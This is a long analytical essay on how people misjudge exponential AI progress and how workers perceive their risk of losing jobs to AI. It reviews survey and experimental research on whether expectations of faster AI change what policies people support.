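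Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other differences. They also had lower net worth, but no more long-term debt relative to their income. Levy and Tasoff (2015) point out in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that the theory predicted this. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that the bias matters outside the laboratory and that people who misjudge compound growth prepare too little for their own futures.

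### A worked example with AI

In a 2025 study, METR found that the length of tasks AI models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose that length is now one hour. If it keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach about 35 hours in three years, after about 5.1 doublings. Someone who remembers that it grew by half an hour in the last seven months, and expects the same increase every seven months, will predict about 3.6 hours.

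| Months from now | Length if it keeps doubling | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| 36 | 35 hours | 3.6 hours |

After seven months the forecast is only half an hour too low, so anyone who checked it then would have little reason to worry, but after three years it is too low by a factor of ten. With Wagenaar and Sagaria's β of 0.2, the three-year forecast would be lower still, at about two hours.

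Recent progress has been faster. The METR figures that Bregman cites, 4 minutes in 2023 and 6 hours in 2025, imply a doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, one hour grows to 512 hours in three years, about three months of full-time work, while the straight-line forecast is 5.5 hours.

### What people believed about AI in 2017

Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) is the most direct attempt to connect exponential growth bias with beliefs about AI. It reports two experiments with several hundred Americans and concludes that the bias leads people to underestimate AI. The University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times and gives the total as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct total is 2^64 cents, or about 184 quadrillion dollars,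 which is a million times larger.

The article grew out of six studies in a doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), which recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The participants answered years before ChatGPT, so the studies are out of date as a measure of public opinion, but they remain useful as tests of how people reason about AI.

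In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, if they could not already. Meikle judged that computers had already done four of them: beating people at matching images, identifying types of cancer, beating professionals at poker and checking legal documents for errors. The median answer was 2030 for cancer and 2020 for the other three. For each task, between 5% and 15% of participants said computers would never manage it. Computers could arguably already do another four tasks, including translating and writing news articles as well as people, with median answers of 2025 or 2030. The median for writing programs comparable to human ones was 2030, which now looks late, since AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

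These people underestimated AI, but exponential growth bias may not be the reason. Answering correctly about something computers could already do didn't require extrapolating a trend. The poker and legal results dated from the year of the survey, so many participants may not have heard about them. The cancer item is also debatable, because the dissertation's main evidence is a television report on IBM's Watson system. Watson matched doctors' choice of treatments, which is a different task from identifying the cancer.

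Meikle also asked 388 people to forecast one of two milestones, and compared their answers with earlier surveys of AI experts. The public gave earlier dates than the experts for both, although Meikle had expected later ones. The median participant gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For an hour-long Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in a typed conversation, the public's date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040.

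The comparison is rough, because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and only 21 of them had forecast when AI would pass the Turing test. Still, if exponential growth bias determined the public's timelines, those timelines should have been later than the experts', unless the experts were just as biased. Later polls have found a similar combination of a low opinion of current AI and a fairly short timeline.

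The bias was easy to reproduce. Meikle asked 455 people to imagine depositing $1 in a bank at a fixed annual rate of return and to guess the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating it. Each person saw one of six rates, and the table gives the results for four of them.

| Annual return | Correct balance after 20 years | Median error | Guessed too low at 20 years | Guessed too low at 40 years |
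|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 61% | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | $66 | 79% | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | $1,048,576 | $1.03 million | 92% | 95% |

At 10%, the median error is exactly what someone would get by adding ten cents a year and arriving at $3. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 230% a year, and at the closest rate Meikle tested, 250%, nearly everyone guessed too low. But people thinking about real technology can do the calculation instead of relying on intuition, as Meikle acknowledges, and a legislature can ask someone to do it.

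### Unwelcome conclusions

People might do the arithmetic correctly and still refuse to believe the answer. Meikle suspected that people discount forecasts of powerful AI because of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence to reach the conclusion they want to be true.

He asked 802 people to choose from a list how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving each year. He then showed them what their answers implied. Someone who had chosen "one thousand times" in favour of humans, and 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the implication averaged 4.29 among those asked about humans and 4.54 among those asked about chimpanzees. Among those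 who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

The University of Kansas describes the corresponding result in the 2024 article as people rejecting unwelcome implications even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. "Rejecting" is too strong for the 2018 figures, since both averages are above the midpoint of 4. Participants were only a little less willing to accept that computers would overtake humans than that they would overtake chimpanzees, and they had reasons besides wishful thinking. They may have thought that human intelligence includes abilities computers will not gain by getting faster. Saying that computers improve by 50% a year also does not commit someone to believing that they will keep doing so for half a century.

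In another experiment, Meikle kept the forecasts the same but varied their stated consequences. The 639 participants were given four statements, including one that computers and robots would be capable of most tasks humans can do today by 2060. Some participants read only the forecast, while others also read that it would free people to pursue their passions, or that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

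This is better evidence of motivated reasoning, because adding an unpleasant consequence reduced agreement and adding a pleasant one did not. But a participant could accept that machines will be capable of most tasks and disagree only about the impact, doubting, as many economists do, that mass unemployment will follow.

Finally, Meikle tested whether the two biases reinforce each other. He told 909 people that computers would either help with or replace a growing number of jobs, and varied the growth rate. People again preferred the pleasant version, by 4.09 to 3.48. They were also less willing to accept that computers would help with or replace humans in essentially all jobs when growth was fast. But fast growth did not make them significantly more resistant to bad news in particular. The effect of the growth rate is hard to interpret because the fast version reached all jobs by 2055 and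 the slow one by 4516, and it is easier to agree that something will happen within 2,500 years.

Meikle advises making people aware that drastic change is possible, because he thinks a false alarm would do far less harm than being caught unaware. That reasoning is plausible for informing people, which takes few resources, but not for every law.

### Would correcting the bias change what people want?

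The best evidence that the bias affects political opinions comes from the coronavirus pandemic. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The average answers formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. People underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

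The researchers then tried to correct the error in an experiment where some participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the true curve than those of people who had not read the warning, and they supported social distancing more.

In another experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then forecast the number 15 days later. Those who had to work up to their answer in five three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the others did, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. Everyone had the same facts, so the difference came from working through what those facts implied. A statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the greater support.

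Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the test with German students in November 2020. The students showed a similarly strong bias even after months of news about the virus. A simple lesson reduced the bias, and students who received it approved of contact restrictions considerably more.

Telling people that the bias exists is not enough to prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) reports that at least 83% of the participants who estimated case numbers thought other people would guess too low, yet they still made the error themselves. Giving a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate reduced the error. METR already reports AI progress as a doubling time, which is probably the right choice. People may also find shrinking quantities easier to judge, since Timmers and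 Wagenaar found smaller errors when a series fell, so a campaign could describe how quickly the cost of a given AI task is falling.

The effect on policy probably would not carry over to AI as neatly. In March 2020 a case count measured the harm itself, and people knew what a larger number meant for hospitals and their families. The length of the software tasks an AI can complete measures an ability, and the harm depends on what firms and governments do with it. The virus also called for an obvious response, keeping people apart within days. Somebody who learns that AI may soon complete week-long tasks might want stricter safety tests, better unemployment benefits or faster adoption.

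Lammers and colleagues think their correction worked where earlier attempts failed partly because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. AI is in the news too, but many people may not feel personally threatened by it, and Meikle's results suggest that some would resist the conclusion even after doing the calculation. The coronavirus studies also measured opinions immediately after the lesson, so they don't show whether the change would last the years it takes to pass a major law. Researchers could directly test whether a similar lesson changes views on AI policy by walking people through several doublings of AI task length, rather than simply giving them AI timelines as other experiments do, and then asking about particular policies.

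### Is AI progress exponential?

Expecting steady growth is a mistake only if growth will keep accelerating. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all of the usual examples of exponential growth have some limit, and that an S-shaped curve may describe them better in the long run. Such a curve looks exponential at first, stops accelerating at an inflection point, and then levels off.

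Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a curve of this kind to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. But the comparison favours their curve because they chose it to minimise this error, measured in task length, so the few latest models with the longest tasks dominate the result. METR fitted the logarithm of task length, which gives a doubling from one minute to two minutes the same weight as one from one hour to two hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

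Their simple curve has its inflection point in June 2025. An S-curve of this type reaches half its maximum height at that point, so task length could never exceed twice its June 2025 level. The METR figures cited by Bregman are 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. Even if AI could already manage 6-hour tasks in June 2025, the ceiling would be 12 hours. AI reached that within months, so the simple curve looks wrong.

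Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss. It treats AI capability as the product of two technologies, each following its own S-curve: base models, which learn from large amounts of text, and the later training that teaches them to reason step by step. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Because the two multiply, rapid gains in reasoning could keep overall progress looking exponential after base models had slowed. The combined model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough.

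The argument is therefore about how often breakthroughs occur. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but see no guarantee that they will continue, and fitting curves to past results cannot show whether they will.

### Extrapolating too far

People who have learned not to assume linear growth can make the opposite mistake and expect exponential growth to continue for too long. The United States had about 200,000 coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached about 410 million by early May, more than the country's population. The advice to think in doublings was sound for forecasting two weeks ahead, but following it for five weeks gave an impossible result.

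O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, warn that society may underestimate AI because people think linearly. They extend the seven-month doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete to 2030, and conclude that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, released in 2023. The arithmetic is correct, but the 5,000-fold increase is in task length. Someone who can complete a ten-week project is not 5,000 times more capable than someone who can only manage five-minute errands. O'Neill and colleagues also say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. A legislator who took the figure literally could easily overestimate the chance of rapid change, which could change whether they support a measure like licensing.

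Experts can also expect a technology to spread sooner than it does. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who described himself as more pessimistic than most experts, said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. Meikle took this as a sign that the public would be surprised by how fast the cars arrived, but in late 2026 people were still driving nearly all the miles covered on U.S. roads.

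Extrapolation has also worked well. In 1990, biochemists set out to transcribe the human genome within 15 years, though they had transcribed only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that rate the project would have taken thousands of years, but they correctly predicted how fast computing would improve, and Meikle notes that they finished in 13 years. Faster computers could speed up the transcription directly, but for self-driving cars to take over the roads, companies also have to build the cars, regulators have to allow them, and millions of people have to give up the ones they own.

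## Surveys of workers: other people's jobs and their own

In surveys, far more workers expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs than their own. Even people who expect AI to improve quickly may not expect to lose their own jobs to it. This affects preparation, because workers save or retrain mainly when they think they are at risk themselves. They may be complacent, but they could also be right that AI will eliminate other people's jobs and not theirs.

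### How large the gap is

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, part of the US central bank, surveyed household heads about AI in December 2024 and again a year later. In the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) report that the share worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. But 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. The gap was especially wide in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 3% worried about their own jobs and 65% expected job cuts in their industry.

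The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, found a smaller gap when it surveyed more than 1,500 workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. Northeastern University and the polling company Gallup had found the same pattern before ChatGPT, in an autumn 2017 postal survey that included 2,871 employed Americans.

| Survey | Own job | Other people's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2017 | 23% very or somewhat worried about losing it to AI | 73% thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created |
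| Boston Fed, 2025 | 10% worried about losing it to AI | 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry |
| EIG | 24% saw AI as a threat to their career | 42% saw AI as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs |

The figures for people's own jobs differ partly because of the wording. The Boston Fed counted only those who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI". EIG's option also covered harm to career opportunities or job satisfaction, so workers could choose it without expecting to lose their jobs.

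Gallup has asked one question repeatedly, so its trend is easier to interpret. In 2023, 22% of workers feared that technology would replace them. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the figure was 27% by September 2026, up seven points in a year.

### Is the gap a bias?

Suppose an industry employs 100 people and will lay off ten of them next year. If all 100 could foresee exactly what would happen, a survey would find that 100% expected layoffs in their industry and 10% expected to lose their own jobs. This gap is wider than the one the Boston Fed found, even though every worker's forecast is correct.

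If each worker thinks their own risk is 10%, they can all expect layoffs without any of them feeling very worried, even if they do not know who will lose their job.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about illness and accidents. Many studies found that people think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to the average person, and researchers concluded that people are unrealistically optimistic. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that unbiased people could produce the same results for purely statistical reasons.

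Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain develop. Suppose everyone knew whether they would get it and compared their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. The 6% who would get it would choose +3, and the other 94% would choose −1. The average answer would be −0.76, which looks like optimism even though everyone knows the truth. In five studies designed to avoid this problem, Harris and colleagues found no evidence of optimism.

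An industry can also shrink without layoffs if firms do not replace people who retire or resign. The Boston Fed's question covered this possibility, so someone with a secure job could reasonably expect a smaller workforce.

To find real overconfidence, researchers could ask workers to estimate the probability that they will lose their jobs, then check later how many did. If a large group's average estimate was 5% but 15% lost their jobs, the group was overconfident. They could also ask each worker how many of 100 people in the same kind of job will lose it. On average, the answers should match the risk that people in that kind of job give for themselves.

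### A one-in-five chance

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They asked workers to estimate the probability of losing their job within two years to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The average estimate was 20%. It was 25% among those who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

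The 20% figure comes only from the March 2026 wave. The first wave did not include the question, and the next four included it only for people who used generative AI at work. The survey also excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

An average risk of 20% can be consistent with the Boston Fed's finding that only 10% were worried, because an average risk is different from a share of worried people. Among workers who did not use AI at work, 53% put their risk below 5%, compared with 40% of those who used it. About 10% of the users put it above 50%. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 50 put their risk at 2%, 40 put it at 30%, and ten put it at 70%. The average is 20%, although only ten of them think they will probably lose their jobs. The 40 in the middle might well tell another pollster that they are not very worried.

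The average may also overstate what workers believe. Harris and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events because there is more room to guess too high than too low. Someone whose true risk is 2% can underestimate it by at most two points but overestimate it by far more.

Hartley and colleagues write that workers' fear of losing a job to AI rivals their fear of losing it for any reason. This comparison is unreliable because the paper's question about AI covers two years, while its figures for the expected risk of job loss from all causes cover one. Those figures are also inconsistent, averaging 16–18% in one place and 13% in another. The paper gives the actual rate of job loss as 16% a year, which would come to about 29% over two years if the risk in each year were independent, but less if the same people lost jobs repeatedly. It is therefore unclear whether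 the 20% figure for AI is more or less than the usual risk.

The 20% forecast looks high, though, compared with what workers say has happened so far. In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans from July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. That is about 1.7% every two years, so AI would have to displace workers roughly twelve times as fast for the forecast to come true. More people reported gains, with 6% saying they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI and 9% saying they had won a promotion or advancement they thought was related to it.

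Dixon's survey covered only people who had a job at the time, so it probably understates job losses. Workers may also not know why they lost a job, especially if their employer blamed AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Even so, these figures don't suggest that the average worker underestimates the risk. They would be a poor guide if job losses accelerated, which is possible given how quickly AI is improving.

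### Are the right people worried?

Workers as a whole could overestimate their risk while those in some occupations underestimate it. Researchers can check this by comparing workers' fears with occupational exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

In 2017, Gallup found that 28% of workers without a bachelor's degree feared losing their jobs to AI, compared with 15% of those with one. Language models later proved better at the graduates' work. Among Americans who expected a net loss of jobs, 62% thought construction or manufacturing would be among the first sectors affected, and only 9% thought law and public policy would be. Graduates may have felt safe partly because they expected AI to take the form of robots. As late as 2023, the Pew Research Center found that workers in industries more exposed to AI saw less risk to their own jobs.

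Fears have since spread to highly educated workers. In the Boston Fed survey, nobody with a doctorate or professional degree worried about losing their job to AI in 2024, but more than a tenth of each group did a year later. Gallup found that Americans in more exposed jobs were more likely to fear losing them than those in less exposed jobs, and that this gap began to widen in early 2026. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the average estimate was 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in less exposed ones.

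The ranking now looks roughly right, but nobody can say whether a five-point difference is large enough, because an exposure score does not predict job loss. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), for instance, measures where AI could plausibly halve the time a task takes, but an employer might respond by giving a faster worker more to do. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) adds that the scores vary substantially with the AI model researchers use to estimate them.

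Surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether using AI makes workers more afraid. Hartley and colleagues compared AI users of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation and found that an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher expected risk. The more fearful half were more likely to use AI for programming and designing technology, while the less fearful half were much more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become afraid when they see AI do a central part of their job. But EIG found that people who did not use AI were 18 points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their careers.

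The questions may explain some of this. EIG made people choose whether AI was a threat, an opportunity or neutral, and it counted personal use as well as use at work. A programmer could call AI an opportunity and still think there is a 25% chance that she will lose her current job to it.

The Boston Fed surveyed workers who had some contact with AI. An estimated 21% of those who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive feared for their jobs, compared with about 6% of those who strongly agreed that it had and about 6% of those who strongly disagreed. These surveys do not follow people as they begin to use AI, so they cannot show whether using it changed anyone's mind. But they give little support to the idea that trying the latest tools would make workers more concerned.

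### What has happened to employment

Hartley and colleagues also looked for signs that AI was already eliminating jobs, using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group that an event affects strongly with the change in a group that it affects less. If job postings fall by 10% in an occupation exposed to AI after the release of ChatGPT, and by 7% in one that AI barely affects, the method attributes the 7% to the wider economy and the other three percentage points to AI. This is valid only if postings in both occupations would have changed equally without AI.

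The study applied this idea to 85 groups of occupations, giving each a "dose" of AI based on its exposure. It found no statistically significant effect on job postings up to February 2025, or on the rate at which workers became unemployed up to November 2025. Where exposure predicted that ten percentage points more workers would use AI, postings fell by an estimated 2.7% relative to other occupations, but the margin of error included both no effect and a fall of about 8%.

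The share of workers who become unemployed each month, normally about 1.1%, rose by an estimated 0.14 points for the same difference in AI use. Hartley and colleagues say the data rule out anything close to the displacement that people fear. But the margin of error allows an increase of up to 0.37 points, a third of the normal rate. Over two years, an increase that large would add about nine job losses per 100 workers.

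The comparison would also show a null result if AI had reduced hiring equally in every occupation. Losses in a small group, such as recent graduates, could disappear in an occupation's average. And workers who answered in March 2026 were forecasting up to March 2028, so data from 2025 cannot prove them wrong. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are misreading their experience or correctly predicting losses that haven't happened yet.

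One version of their analysis, which used an exposure score from Anthropic, did find an effect. Postings were 11% lower for each ten-point increase in predicted AI use. They give this result less weight because the score depends on how much people actually use AI. Firms already cutting costs may adopt AI more quickly, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that had another cause.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, but the effects so far on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, with a small margin of error.

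Young workers in the United States seem to be doing worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August 2026, uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It found no widespread job loss across the economy. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

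Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused this. Exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes followed different trends before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. When the researchers adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points.

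Other details make AI a more plausible cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant.

These findings are compatible with the null results. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a 19% shortfall among them would reduce total employment by less than 2%, which is easy to miss in data on whole occupations. The shortfall also came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, which would not increase layoffs.

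This may help explain the gap in the surveys. If firms shrink by hiring fewer beginners, their existing employees can be right both to feel safe and to expect fewer jobs in their industry. Surveys of workers leave out the applicants who weren't hired, unless they have found another job.

### Training, saving and insurance

A worker's decision to retrain depends on the risk to her own job. Suppose a course costs $2,000 and would save her $20,000 in lost earnings if AI took her job. Without other benefits, the course is worth taking only if she thinks the risk is above 10%. About half the workers in the survey by Hartley and colleagues put their own risk below 5%, so they would turn the course down no matter how many layoffs they expected elsewhere. If they are right about that risk, persuading them to take the course would waste their time and money.

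Workers who want training may not be able to get it. In 2017, Gallup found that 49% would look to an employer for training if they lost their jobs to new technology. Northeastern University's *Higher education must change to prepare Americans for artificial intelligence revolution* reported that 51% of white-collar workers, but only 34% of blue-collar workers, were confident that they could get the education or training they would need. *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees* (Reese, 2026) reported that employers were not offering the training or guidance that workers needed. Low take-up of training is therefore weak evidence that workers are complacent.

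Fear can also affect how much people save. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that workers change their spending when they think they might be laid off. Saving more is sensible for a household at risk of losing income. But if millions of people cut their spending because they overestimate that risk, businesses would lose customers and might lay off workers who would otherwise have kept their jobs.

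Voluntary insurance would probably work badly. In the industry that lays off ten of its 100 workers, an insurer that paid $15,000 to each of the ten would have to charge every worker $1,500 to break even. A worker who puts her own risk at 2% would expect to get back only $300 on average, so she would probably refuse, even if she was certain that layoffs were coming. One who puts it at 30% would expect $4,500 and would join. If these estimates were roughly accurate, the insurer would attract mostly high-risk customers and have to raise its price, which would drive away more of the others. A compulsory public scheme avoids this problem, but passing one may require support from voters who feel safe themselves.

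Cash would not make up for everything a worker loses, either. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that 20% of workers would stay in their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

Unemployment benefits usually depend on having had a job. A government that prepared only for layoffs would do little for young people who never get hired, the group with the most evidence of harm so far. Apprenticeships or subsidies for hiring beginners would help them more directly.

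## Do people who expect faster AI want different policies?

Apprenticeships and hiring subsidies need political support, including from voters who feel safe in their own jobs. People who think the public underestimates AI tend to assume that voters would give this support if they knew how fast it was advancing. The Sentience Institute relies on the same assumption in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* when it infers that short timelines would bring support for AI legislation.

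An ordinary poll cannot show whether expecting faster AI changes which policies people want, because people who expect it may also be younger, follow the news more closely or already favour public spending. In a survey experiment, researchers show a forecast to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone the same questions. With enough participants, the two halves are alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If 62% of those who read the forecast support retraining and 58% of the others do, reading it raised support by about four percentage points.

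### Job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060

The most direct test is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group was given a different year for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no timeline.

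Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss. They also did not raise support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, or money for retraining. But when Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found that the forecasts increased concern about job loss due to technology without changing policy preferences.

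The UC Merced news article *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) is inconsistent about how the forecasts affected worry. It says in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The published abstract fits the second version better. The article also reports that the forecasts barely changed participants' estimates of when job losses would occur.

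The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610), or about 5.6 percentage points. Comparing all three forecast groups with the control group reduces the margin to about 4.6 points. If a text had raised support for retraining by three points, the effect would probably have gone unnoticed, but a ten-point increase would have been obvious.

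### Earlier warnings about automation

Zhang had found much the same before ChatGPT. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019; experiments published in 2022) describes three experiments in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. Some participants read about automation in general and others about the risk to their own jobs. In this case the information did change what people believed about the risk, but not their policy preferences.

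Other researchers have found effects, though not always on the policies they expected. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that information about technological risks made Spanish participants more supportive of slowing technology down to protect workers, but not of compensating workers. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a Naked Capitalism column by the researchers who ran another experiment, reports that fear of automation did lead workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. Those workers planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation.

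An average can also hide opposite changes in different groups. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on work, which reduced their concerns. The information raised or lowered their demand for policy, depending on what they had believed beforehand. If a message raises support by six points among half the population and lowers it by six points among the other half, the average change is zero.

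Most studies that simply compare people at higher and lower risk from automation find that those at higher risk want more compensation, according to the review *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). The experiments it covers find weaker effects or none. Part of the link in ordinary surveys may therefore come from other differences between the two groups, such as income or education. But the effects in experiments may also be weaker because reading a paragraph about automation is a much milder experience than working for years in a factory that is replacing people with robots.

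### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger and colleagues wanted a stronger treatment than reading a paragraph, so they had people use ChatGPT. In July 2023, YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers asked 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the other 537 to work without it.

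Those who used ChatGPT were no more likely to think they would lose their jobs to technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see benefits from AI for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Yet they were more supportive of government-provided training. There was weaker evidence that they also wanted the government to guarantee jobs and a decent standard of living for the unemployed.

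Haslberger and colleagues call this a "sociotropic" response, meaning that people consider society as a whole and not only themselves. On this account, participants expected to do well out of AI but thought others might not, and wanted the state to help those others. This is plausible, but the researchers had not registered the hypothesis in advance, and they did not ask in any of their main questions whether other people would lose their jobs to AI. The sample also over-represented men, and the averages depend heavily on them. Men's support for training rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's did not change. Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points among men and fell by about the same amount among women.

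The participants who used AI thought better of it and wanted fewer limits on it, which complicates Bregman's hope that sceptics would take AI more seriously if they tried it again. They might react differently now. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that the tools of mid-2023 were new and not yet a normal part of office work. A chatbot that improves an email looks like a helpful assistant, but people may see a system that finishes a day's work alone as more of a replacement.

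In an experiment, Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Together with the Spanish result, this suggests that people who see technology as a threat to workers are more likely to change their minds about restricting it than about the welfare state.

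### What a political speech can change

Battiston and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment of their own, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either a statement by a fictitious politician or nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to promote AI and protect workers. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read nothing.

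| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64%, among those who read no statement, to roughly 71%. The effect ranged from 11 points in Italy to a statistically insignificant 3 points in Germany. It was about twice as large among people who read carefully enough to make fewer than three mistakes on questions about the text.

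General demand for action did not clearly lead to demand for particular measures. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. If optimistic and pessimistic statements have the same effect on support for these policies, pessimism cannot be the reason. People may become more willing to support a policy after thinking about AI for a few minutes.

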